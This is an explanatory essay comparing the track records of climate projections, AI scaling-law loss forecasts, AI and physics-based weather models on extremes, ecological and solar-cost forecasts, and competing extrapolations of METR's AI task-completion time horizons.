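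The date when long-term warming reaches 1.5 °C is a far better test of a projection for the century than a single month. The average CMIP3 and CMIP5 models put that date around 2030, and the average CMIP6 model around 2025. If recent trends continue, the observed 20-year average will reach 1.5 °C between 2026 and 2029. The University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster* (2026) estimates that human-caused warming alone was 1.37 °C in 2025 and will pass 1.5 °C in about four years. So the date from the older models will probably be a few years too late at most. That is a good result for models that have so much trouble with clouds and ocean patterns.

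The next few decades are less certain. Gyuleva and colleagues checked whether wrong inputs could explain the recent mismatch and found no systematic difference between the post-2014 forcing assumed in the models and later estimates of the real forcing, though regional errors in aerosols remain possible. Their best estimate of the transient response is 2.25 °C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8 °C, which means 25% more warming for the same emissions.

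Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, presents this as proof that the hot models were right, but Gyuleva told Aris that the result needs "more evidence from different sources". Steven Sherwood, who led the 2020 assessment of climate sensitivity, called the result plausible but pointed out that the steep warming of recent years will raise such estimates whatever method researchers use.

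### One prediction for GPT-4

The best-known forecast of a language model's loss comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of smaller models with the same methods as GPT-4 and fitted the usual formula, a power law in compute plus an irreducible loss, to their results. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any results from that run, it predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of the training data.

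The GPT-4 Technical Report says that the fitted law predicted the model's loss "with high accuracy" and includes a chart showing GPT-4's loss on the fitted curve. It gives no figure for the error. It also omits the model's size, data and compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the calculation.

Even the distance of the extrapolation is slightly unclear. OpenAI writes that the smaller models used "at most 10,000x less compute", which could mean that the smallest model had a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute or that the largest did. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) takes it to mean the largest, which is the usual reading and implies a longer extrapolation. In the report's abstract, OpenAI claims only a factor of at least 1,000.

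OpenAI had also worked to make the result predictable. It could not practically test many settings at full size, so it designed its training methods to behave the same way at every scale. An accurate forecast therefore reflects the engineering as well as the scaling law.

### Forecasts announced in advance

A more informative case comes from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open. Marin's *About Delphi* (2026) describes a family of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP of compute. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered its forecast for the largest, which has 25 billion parameters, before it knew the outcome. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss, although it extrapolated 300-fold in compute from runs that covered only about a 100-fold range.

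Most of a large model's loss is irreducible, so even a bad forecast can look close in percentage terms. Marin's 0.2% error is easier to judge against the error from forecasting no improvement. The corrected Chinchilla constants give a rough estimate of that error, although Marin's text and tokens are different. With those constants, 300 times the compute lowers the loss from about 2.37 to 2.02, so a forecast of no improvement would be about 17% too high. Marin's error is around a ninetieth of that, which is a skill score of about 0.99 on the climate studies' scale.

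That is far above the 0.69 for climate, but the climate modellers had a harder job. They had to guess future emissions, while Marin chose the model size, the amount of text and the training settings itself. Training runs also aren't affected by natural fluctuations like El Niño. Marin could measure how much chance matters by training several copies of a model from different random starting points, but climate scientists can't rerun the Earth's climate.

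In a smaller test of the same kind, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law for models trained repeatedly on the same text, then checked it on models two to 20 times larger than any in the fit. It reports that the law "transfers cleanly" to them, even for amounts of text well outside the fitted range.

### Some misses

Marin has also published a forecast that turned out wrong, because the model did better than predicted. In spring 2026 it preregistered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for any one token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the finished model had a lower loss.

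*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) trains a neural network to correct the Chinchilla formula's predictions using details such as the learning rate. At the largest size tested, about a billion parameters, the formula again predicted too high a loss. The corrected forecast also tended to be too high, partly because the network added its correction to the formula's inflated prediction. A model of that size is small by current standards, so a fitted law can go wrong well below the scale of a commercial system.

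Scaling laws can also miss in a way that a comparison of final losses doesn't show, because they assume that training goes smoothly. When Marin trained a model with 32 billion parameters, the loss repeatedly jumped upward, far more often than Marin had seen before. A curve fitted to the losses of healthy small models could not have predicted these jumps. In its log of the repair, Marin described trial runs at 22 and 70 billion parameters as "buttery smooth". The team eventually had to change the network's design partway through the 32-billion-parameter run.

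Scaling-law forecasts have a weaker record in the wider literature than the successes suggest. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that the promise of predicting large runs from small ones "proved difficult to keep". It cites the disagreement between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups and a 2025 survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and laws fitted to small models unreliable. Marin's result is consistent with this, because the team used one carefully controlled recipe throughout, while the survey covered laws from many groups with different methods.

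### Thirteen doublings and 0.6

AI forecasters have extrapolated much further than climate scientists, if one counts how often the input doubled.

| Step | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, pre-industrial level to 420 parts per million | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Carbon dioxide, 1988 to 2017, the test of Hansen's projections | 1.16 | 0.2 |
| Carbon dioxide, from 420 parts per million to twice the pre-industrial level | 1.33 | 0.4 |
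| Compute, Marin's forecast | 300 | 8 |
| Compute, GPT-4 forecast, usual reading | 10,000 | 13 |
| Compute, growth to 2030 if the recent pace continues | 3,000 | 12 |

Measured in doublings, a fitted law with no agreed theory behind it has held over a range about 20 times as long as the rise in carbon dioxide that people have caused since 1850. This is evidence for scaling laws, because the GPT-4 and Marin forecasts would have failed if such curves usually bent after a few doublings.

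But a doubling is a different size of change in each case. Doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C, enough to alter its ice, clouds and oceans. Doubling compute removes about 11% of the reducible loss, if the exponent is close to 1/6. Carbon dioxide also can't go through about thirteen doublings, because 10,000 times the pre-industrial level would be 2.8 million parts per million, nearly three times as much gas as there is air.

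It makes more sense to compare the range of each test with the range of the forecast people want. Carbon dioxide would reach twice its pre-industrial level after another 0.4 of a doubling, which is less than the rise so far. In AI, another 12 doublings would cover about the same range as the GPT-4 test. By that standard, both fields have tested their forecasts over roughly the right range. However, the GPT-4 forecast covered only models trained by one method. Developers will surely change their methods and data by 2030, and each change may require a new fit.

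The input can also stay within a familiar range while something else changes, and counting doublings of the input would not reveal that change. Carbon dioxide has risen steadily, yet the pattern of ocean warming surprised climate modellers. For a language model, the equivalent might be running out of fresh text.

### Which forecasts get published?

Hausfather and colleagues set their criteria and then counted every projection they found that met them, including the inaccurate ones, so "14 of 17" is a meaningful success rate. There is no comparable figure for AI forecasts, because laboratories train many models and decide which forecasts to report. OpenAI made its GPT-4 prediction early in the training run but published it only afterwards, so it could have left out a failure. Readers who see one successful forecast cannot tell how many unreported ones failed.

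Commercial secrecy makes this worse because it hides the largest runs, which would test the laws hardest. Marin's largest forecasts were for runs of 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute in the biggest runs today. Larger developers could solve the problem by adopting Marin's practice of registering forecasts in advance. Outsiders could then count the misses as well as the successes, as climate scientists have been able to do for decades.

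Both records also cover only the quantity that is easiest to predict. Global temperature is an average over the whole planet, and loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so many local errors cancel. Climate models do worse on other measures. For instance, the Earth's energy imbalance has been rising about twice as fast as the models projected, according to work that Gyuleva and colleagues cite.

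For AI, the corresponding question is how far loss determines what a model can do. In the experiments in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, models with the same loss performed about equally well on other tests, whether they were trained on repeated or paraphrased text, but their training recipes were closely related. An accurate loss forecast does not mean that forecasts of other things, such as the length of the tasks that AI can complete, will also be accurate.

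## Do forecasts built on mechanisms beat forecasts fitted to data?

The track records of climate projections and scaling laws can't show which kind of forecast is better, because they concern different quantities. A direct comparison requires both methods to forecast the same thing. Weather forecasters have run the largest comparisons of this kind.

A physics-based weather model takes the measured state of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change, using the equations of fluid motion and approximate formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes. An AI weather model is a neural network that learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. It still relies partly on physics. Most AI models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with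 its own physics-based model. Most also take the starting state of each forecast from a physics-based system.

### Ordinary days and record days

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai. Over land in 2020, all three AI models predicted wind speed better than HRES, almost regardless of how many days ahead they were forecasting. GraphCast and Fuxi also predicted temperature better in most comparisons.

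The researchers then looked only at cases in which a place broke its own record for that calendar month, as set between 1979 and 2017, the years of data used to train the AI models. There were 162,751 such cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind (neighbouring places in the same heatwave count separately). In these cases, HRES beat every AI model at nearly all forecast lengths, and its lead was largest for forecasts a few days ahead.

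The AI forecasts were too cool during record heat and too warm during record cold. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather passed the record. Unlike the equations in HRES, the AI models behaved as if they had a soft limit near the most extreme value in their training data.

Choosing cases by the observed weather can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with cases in which the forecast, rather than the observed weather, broke the record, and HRES still performed best.

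### A rematch with probabilities

Another handicap for the three AI models was that they were trained to minimize squared error, which favors forecasting the average of all likely outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34 °C or 40 °C, and the local record is 38 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 37 °C, so the network will not forecast a record even if it has learned the probabilities exactly. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it would forecast either 34 °C or 40 °C.

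Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University, called the three models an "older generation" in Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Newer models produce an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible outcomes that forecasters can use to estimate probabilities. Zhang and colleagues expected the newer models to have similar trouble with record-breaking weather because they learn from the same data.

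That expectation was wrong for heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's probabilistic models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for all land areas in 2022. The table shows the results for record-breaking heat. The first column gives the improvement in the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the forecast probabilities, for forecasts three days ahead. The second covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

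| Forecast | Improvement on the physics ensemble | Records hotter than every member of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| Physics ensemble with a statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (a version of GenCast) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The statistical correction in the second row uses only six constants for each place and forecast length, which Wessel and colleagues fitted using the forecasts from 2018 and 2019. It removed most of the physics ensemble's complete misses, but it also made the forecasts predict records too often.

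The result depends partly on which data count as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which contained 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and the two sets had only 317,268 in common. With ERA5 as the truth, the physics ensemble did better than the AI models on records at midnight Greenwich time, though not at noon. The AI models did 7 to 19% better when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, so their advantage on heat is fairly convincing. But the study covers only one year and does not examine cold or wind.

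### Hiding the strongest storms

A temperature that breaks the July record in London would be ordinary in Madrid. An AI model's global training data may therefore include plenty of weather similar to a local record, but from other places. Researchers have to control the training data to test whether a model can forecast something stronger than anything in it.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the AI model FourCastNet on several versions of the 1979–2015 record. One version excluded every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above. They tested the trained models on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class.

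Models trained on data that included strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated their strength. Models trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. They predicted that Hurricane Lee in 2023 would weaken from the start and then slowly recover to about Category 3, but it grew into a Category 5 hurricane. Yet they forecast ordinary weather as well as the other models did. Removing the same number of samples at random did not make the forecasts worse, so the smaller amount of training data was not the cause.

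Two further results show what kind of training data the network needs. The reduced data still included powerful storms outside the tropics, with air pressure as low as in a Category 5 cyclone, but these did not help, presumably because they draw their energy from a different process. When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the network could still forecast some of that ocean's strongest storms after training on strong cyclones in the others.

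The same group found a natural example in Dubai, where a storm in April 2024 brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide. The highest value in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres, but five days before the storm, GraphCast forecast more than 50. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, then trained GraphCast further on data altered so that similar storms elsewhere never brought more than 30 millimetres, and left the data for Dubai unchanged. The rainfall forecast for the storm fell to slightly over 30 millimetres, although the forecast winds and pressures were still about right.

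GraphCast had therefore applied what it learned from heavy rain in other places to Dubai, rather than extrapolating from Dubai's own lighter storms. Sun and colleagues report that ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately. That model does not depend on similar storms in a training set.

This partly reconciles Wessel's result with Zhang's soft cap. Most local heat records have probably been matched elsewhere in the data. A heatwave hotter than any similar one on Earth would be a harder test, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out failure in that case.

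Cyclone forecasts show that a learned model's weakness can come from its data instead of its method. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 forecast a cyclone's position better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 2025 storms it scored. But the model's peak winds were too weak, as they are in ERA5, part of its training data, whose grid is too coarse for the core of a cyclone. Google DeepMind added a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones to the training data of a related model. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model forecasts wind strength better than a specialized physics-based model. Its average position error five days ahead is 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble.

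Fitted models can still be less accurate when forecasting rare behaviour. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on storms that abruptly changed direction.

### Regional climate from a straight line

Climate scientists use emulators, which approximate a full climate model with much less computation, to explore many emissions scenarios. One of the simplest is linear pattern scaling, which fits a straight line between the global average temperature and the local climate in each place. If a region has warmed 1.5 °C for each degree of global warming, the emulator projects that it will keep warming at that ratio.

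*The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (2024), an MIT study published in a journal in 2025, compared this method with deep learning on ClimateBench, a standard test. The emulators learned from a climate model's results for scenarios with higher and lower emissions, then had to reproduce its results for a scenario with moderate emissions. The straight-line method predicted rainfall and regional temperature more accurately than a neural network with 100 million parameters.

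The result for rainfall was suspicious because rainfall does not respond to warming in a straight line. It arose because ClimateBench averages only three runs of the climate model for each scenario, which leaves noise from chance wet and dry years in the data. A flexible neural network fits that noise as if it were part of the response to emissions. With averages of 50 runs from another climate model, straight-line fits still predicted temperature better, but a neural network could predict rainfall better.

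Both methods are fitted to simulations, although people sometimes describe the comparison as physics against AI. The simple method needs very few constants because physics gives a reason to expect roughly straight lines for temperature. A network has to learn the same pattern from noisy data.

Neither emulator had to forecast a climate warmer than the ones in its training data. In 2024, Thomas Rackow and colleagues tested three AI weather models in a warmer climate, using starting conditions from a simulation that was 2.9 °C warmer. The short-range forecasts were still skilful, but two of the models drifted back towards the cooler climate they were trained on. A small drift does little damage to a forecast for next week, but it would remove part of the warming that a projection for 2100 is meant to estimate.

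Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) therefore propose testing AI climate models on their response to greenhouse gases and on conditions outside the training data, rather than relying on weather forecast accuracy alone.

### Could "no change" beat the greenhouse effect?

The simplest statistical forecast of global temperature is that it will stay the same. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, two specialists in forecasting methods, argued that climate projections should have to beat this forecast before governments rely on them. The blog post *Time series forecasting for global temperature* calls statistical methods of this kind an "outside view" of climate forecasting.

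Green, Armstrong and the astrophysicist Willie Soon carried out the test in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making* (2009). Using the British temperature record from 1850 to 2007, they found that a no-change forecast was wrong by an average of 0.18 °C after 20 years and 0.24 °C after 50. They then applied a warming rate of 0.03 °C a year, from the IPCC's 1992 report, to the years from 1851 to 1975. The resulting errors were more than seven times as large as those of the no-change forecast.

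Green and colleagues' test was unfair to the physics because it applied the IPCC's projected warming rate without the rapidly growing emissions that the projection assumed. Over 124 years, that rate adds up to 3.7 °C. But carbon dioxide rose only from about 285 to 331 parts per million in that period, roughly a fifth of a doubling. The IPCC now estimates that the transient response to a doubling is 1.8 °C, which implies only about 0.4 °C of warming for that rise.

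They also compared the no-change forecast with the IPCC's rate from 1992 to 2008, the only years in which that rate was a real forecast, and found almost no difference. Sixteen years was too short to separate them. At the observed warming rate of about 0.23 °C per decade, a no-change forecast from 1992 would have been about 0.76 °C too low by 2025, and the IPCC's rate about 0.23 °C too high.

The old climate projections that Hausfather and colleagues scored did well in the same comparison. Their average skill score was 0.69, which means that their errors were typically about a third as large as those of a forecast of no change.

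Physics had its greatest advantage over fitted trends when the past trend did not continue. Around 1970, a trend fitted to the previous few decades would have predicted flat or slightly falling temperatures, and physics was the main reason to expect warming. Once the warming was under way, a straight line fitted to recent years became a reasonable forecast for the next decade or two.

### The right equations with the wrong constants

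Knowing the mechanism does not guarantee a good forecast. In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) simulated animal populations with ecological models and added noise to the data. "Model-free" methods, which assume no equations, then forecast the rest of each series more accurately than the model that had generated it, fitted to the same data. A model-free method might search the past for moments that resemble the present and use what came next as its forecast.

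The simplest of the models has one equation:

next year's population = r × N × (1 − N/K)

N is this year's population, r is the growth rate, and K sets the scale of the population. With r = 3.7 and K = 1, the population is chaotic, meaning tiny differences grow quickly. Two populations that start at 0.30 and 0.31 reach 0.74 and 0.40 after eight years.

Chaos made the model's constants hard to estimate. Perretti and colleagues used the right equation but estimated its constants from noisy counts, and the estimates were often far from the true values. Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, explain why. In a 50-year simulation, even the true growth rate produces a population that soon diverges from the data, because the starting population is never known exactly. A lower growth rate that produces a steady population stays closer to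 the data on average, so the fitting procedure selects it.

To solve this problem, Hartig and Dormann split the 50 years into ten five-year pieces and fit them all at once, each with its own starting population. Five years is too short for the differences to grow much. Their estimates of r were almost exactly right, and their short-term forecasts had smaller errors than those Perretti and colleagues had published for the model-free methods. They did this only for the simplest of the four models in the original study. They expected it to work for the others but did not show that it would.

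Chaos also limits how well any model can forecast. Hartig and Dormann point out that far enough ahead, even the true equation with the true constants has typical errors about 1.4 times as large as those from forecasting the long-run average. The simulated population swings as widely as the real one but at the wrong times. A single weather simulation does worse than an average for the same reason, and the larger errors do not mean that the equation is wrong.

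Real ecosystems are harder, because nobody knows the true equations. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, a later contribution to this debate, gives the gap between the real system and the model as a second reason why mechanistic forecasts can lose. Results from the field go both ways:

- **Salmon.** George Sugihara's team used a model-free method to forecast the 2014 salmon run in Canada's Fraser River, and Quanta Magazine (2015) reports that it was more precise than any other method.
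- **Lynx.** *Using predator-prey models on the Canadian lynx series* (2012) describes a small model of lynx and their prey, fitted to the first 80 years of a record and tested on the next 34. It had a typical error of 1,480 animals. A standard statistical model with more than twice as many constants had an error of 1,600, even though it was fitted to the whole record.
- **Epidemics.** *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* compared 14 statistical and mechanistic models on simulated outbreaks, one and two weeks ahead. Every model was the best at some point and the worst at another.

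### The falling price of solar power

Solar power is the clearest case in which a simple fitted law beat more elaborate forecasts outside the range of past data. The law, known as Wright's law, holds that the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. For solar panels that percentage has been about 20%, which corresponds to a power law:

cost ∝ (total production)^(−0.32)

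The main alternatives to forecasts fitted to data were the energy-economy models that governments use to plan for climate change. These models represent investment, fuel prices and competition between technologies. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from such models for how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

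Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year cuts the cost by 23%, and a fall of 15% a year cuts it by 80%. The world's solar capacity grew about eighteenfold in that decade, which is a little over four doublings. With a 20% fall per doubling, Wright's law gives a cut of about 60%, which is still too small but much closer to 80% than the 23% cut is.

Human experts did no better than the energy models. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' earlier forecasts for six energy technologies with the costs observed in 2019. Simple formulas fitted to past costs and production did better than the experts, but nearly all forecasts of both kinds underestimated progress.

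This victory is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, Wright's law needs future production as an input, and my calculation above used the actual figure, which nobody knew in 2010. Second, the structural models were not built on a mechanism in the way a radiation calculation is. Nobody can measure in a laboratory how quickly engineers will find cheaper ways to make a solar cell, so modellers had to assume a rate of improvement, and often a minimum cost as well, and they assumed too little improvement.

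### Range and inputs

Much of the difference in results between these contests depends on whether the test went beyond the data used for fitting and whether forecasters could measure the inputs that the mechanism needs.

| Contest | Beyond the fitted data? | Mechanism's inputs measurable? | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weather | No | Yes | Learned models |
| Record heat | In that place, but mostly not worldwide | Yes | Older learned models lost, newer ones won |
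| Regional temperature in new scenarios | No | Yes, from simulations | Straight lines |
| Global temperature since 1970 | Yes | Mostly | Physics |
| Simulated populations | No | No, fitted to noisy counts | Model-free, until a better fit reversed it |
| Cost of solar power | Yes | No | Fitted power law |

Forecasts built on mechanisms do best when the future differs from the past and someone can measure the inputs separately. Global temperature meets both conditions, except that some inputs, such as aerosols, are uncertain. When training data is plentiful and resembles the test cases, a learned model can match or beat a physics-based one, partly because it also captures processes that the physics-based model represents with crude parameterizations. When the inputs are unknown, the mechanistic model must also be fitted to data, and it may fail in more ways than a simple curve.

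Six cases chosen because researchers had studied them cannot establish a rule. It is also hard to know in advance whether a test will fall outside the range of the data used for fitting. The Dubai experiment showed how much a network can learn from data from other places, which makes record heat a less clear example than it first seemed.

### A scaling law is not a neural network

*Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) reports that large networks for forecasting time series struggle to beat even simple baselines over long ranges, and contrasts this with physical laws. A scaling law with two or three constants is closer in form to a physical law than to such a network. The failures of AI weather models may therefore not carry over to AI scaling laws, even though scaling laws are also fitted and forecasters always use them outside the fitted range.

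The AI weather forecasts have a soft cap because a network with millions of parameters learns how to behave only where it has data. A power law has the same form everywhere, so it fails by continuing on the same slope after the real curve has bent, rather than by drifting back towards the losses of the small models. Retraining a network without its most extreme examples therefore reveals little about scaling laws. A closer equivalent for a scaling law is to fit it only to small runs and check it on larger ones, as Marin did.

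A formula with few constants is also less able to fit noise. This matters for scaling laws because they are typically fitted to tens or hundreds of training runs, whereas an AI weather model learns from decades of global weather data. On ClimateBench, where noise was a problem, straight-line fits predicted better than the large neural network.

Of these cases, Wright's law is the most similar to a scaling law. Both are power laws with constants fitted to past data, and both need a forecast of their input, which is production for Wright's law and compute for a scaling law. Solar costs show that such a law can remain useful over several doublings while more detailed models go badly wrong, but they don't show that every fitted trend will last. Way and colleagues also found that the costs of fossil fuels and nuclear power have shown no comparable long-term decline, so a forecaster has to know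 which technologies follow the law.

The most relevant test would compare a fitted scaling law with a theory that predicts a model's loss from separately measured inputs. No one can run that test yet, because existing theories do not supply the coefficients. For now, the alternatives to a scaling law are other curves and expert judgement, and simple fitted laws have done well against alternatives of this kind.

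## What does a theory add to a good fit?

Curves that fit the same data almost equally well can give different forecasts beyond it, as the two fits to the Chinchilla runs did. The rival curves that forecasters drew in 2025 for the length of tasks AI can complete diverged more sharply, and later measurements have tested them.

### Eleven points and six curves

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and that the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would. The 80% horizon is shorter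 because it requires a higher success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, used 80% horizons to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, thought such an AI would need a horizon of 1.5 months of working time, while another, Eli Lifland, thought it would need a horizon of 10 years.

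Both gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6. These times add up to a finite total:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon is therefore infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. titotal (2025) pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that even a model with a one-nanosecond horizon would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

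titotal, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three constants. Both fit the points closely, and the difference between the fits was negligible. For 2030, one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Finally, titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none of them.

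| Curve | Story behind it | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* | Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI also speeds up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | The fast growth of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual speed-up | A simple curve through all the data continues | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
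| METR's trend | The average growth since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

In June 2025, people could look at the same chart and expect superhuman coders in a year, in ten years or not at all. Some of the curves fit the early points badly, but their supporters had reasons for ignoring those points.

Lifland replied in the comments, also on behalf of his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. They accepted several corrections, dropped one argument and paid titotal a $500 bounty, but did not accept that the critique overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland's updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. He also defended using judgement where data were missing, and called the model the "least bad" one available.

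The main disagreement was about mechanism. Lifland argued that long tasks require few skills that shorter ones don't, so going from 100 years to 1,000 should be easier for an AI than going from one day to ten. titotal argued the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and the internet has far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones. Eleven data points could not settle this, but a tested theory of how models learn to do long tasks would have.

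### Which curves survived?

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish has been doubling every 3.6 months.

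The two fastest curves are wrong. Both required an 80% horizon of 1.5 months, or more than six working weeks, by mid-2026.

METR's own long-run trend was too slow. If the working-week figure is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is now about 7 hours. Doubling every seven months from 15 minutes in early 2025 would have brought it to less than 2 hours. Forecasts that allowed for some acceleration were also too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, she writes in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, this already felt "much too conservative".

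The two remaining curves are the new normal and the gradual speed-up. If the 80% horizon starts at 7 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 1.5 months around the middle of 2028, halfway between the dates those two curves give.

The last gasp also remains possible, in a weak sense. Its ceiling of 10 hours applies to the 80% horizon, which may not have reached it yet. There is no sign of the slowdown that should come before a ceiling, but titotal chose 10 hours arbitrarily, and a believer could raise it to 100. METR's page explains that data can't exclude this because the early part of a curve that levels off looks just like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

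The horizon estimates are rough. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5 to 66. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it has since added longer tasks. METR (2026) reports that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, yet no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. At the present pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so an error of that size matters much less than choosing the wrong curve.

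Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. The horizon of a steadily improving model would therefore rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and more slowly after that. The best models' 50% horizons were already past 30 minutes by the spring of 2025, so this pattern can't explain why growth has sped up since and, if anything, makes the recent growth more impressive.

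It took about 18 months of data to eliminate three of the six curves, and most of the disagreement about the 2030s remains.

### Knowing when a law should stop

A theory can show where a fitted curve will fail, which is information the curve itself doesn't contain. Carbon dioxide's weaker absorption bands begin to matter above about 4,000 parts per million, so physicists know roughly where the logarithmic rule ends, although no one has ever observed the Earth's air at that concentration.

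AI forecasters have tried to reason this way about the recent speed-up. Its most likely cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards completed tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, put the growth in horizons at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning is that while reinforcement learning uses 1% of a developer's computing budget, the developer can increase it tenfold with little effect on total spending, but once it uses half, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

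This is a better kind of forecast than any of the six curves because it gives a reason for the bend and a quantity to watch. The bend has not appeared so far, though the prediction has another year to run. The November measurements show a doubling every 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth a year.

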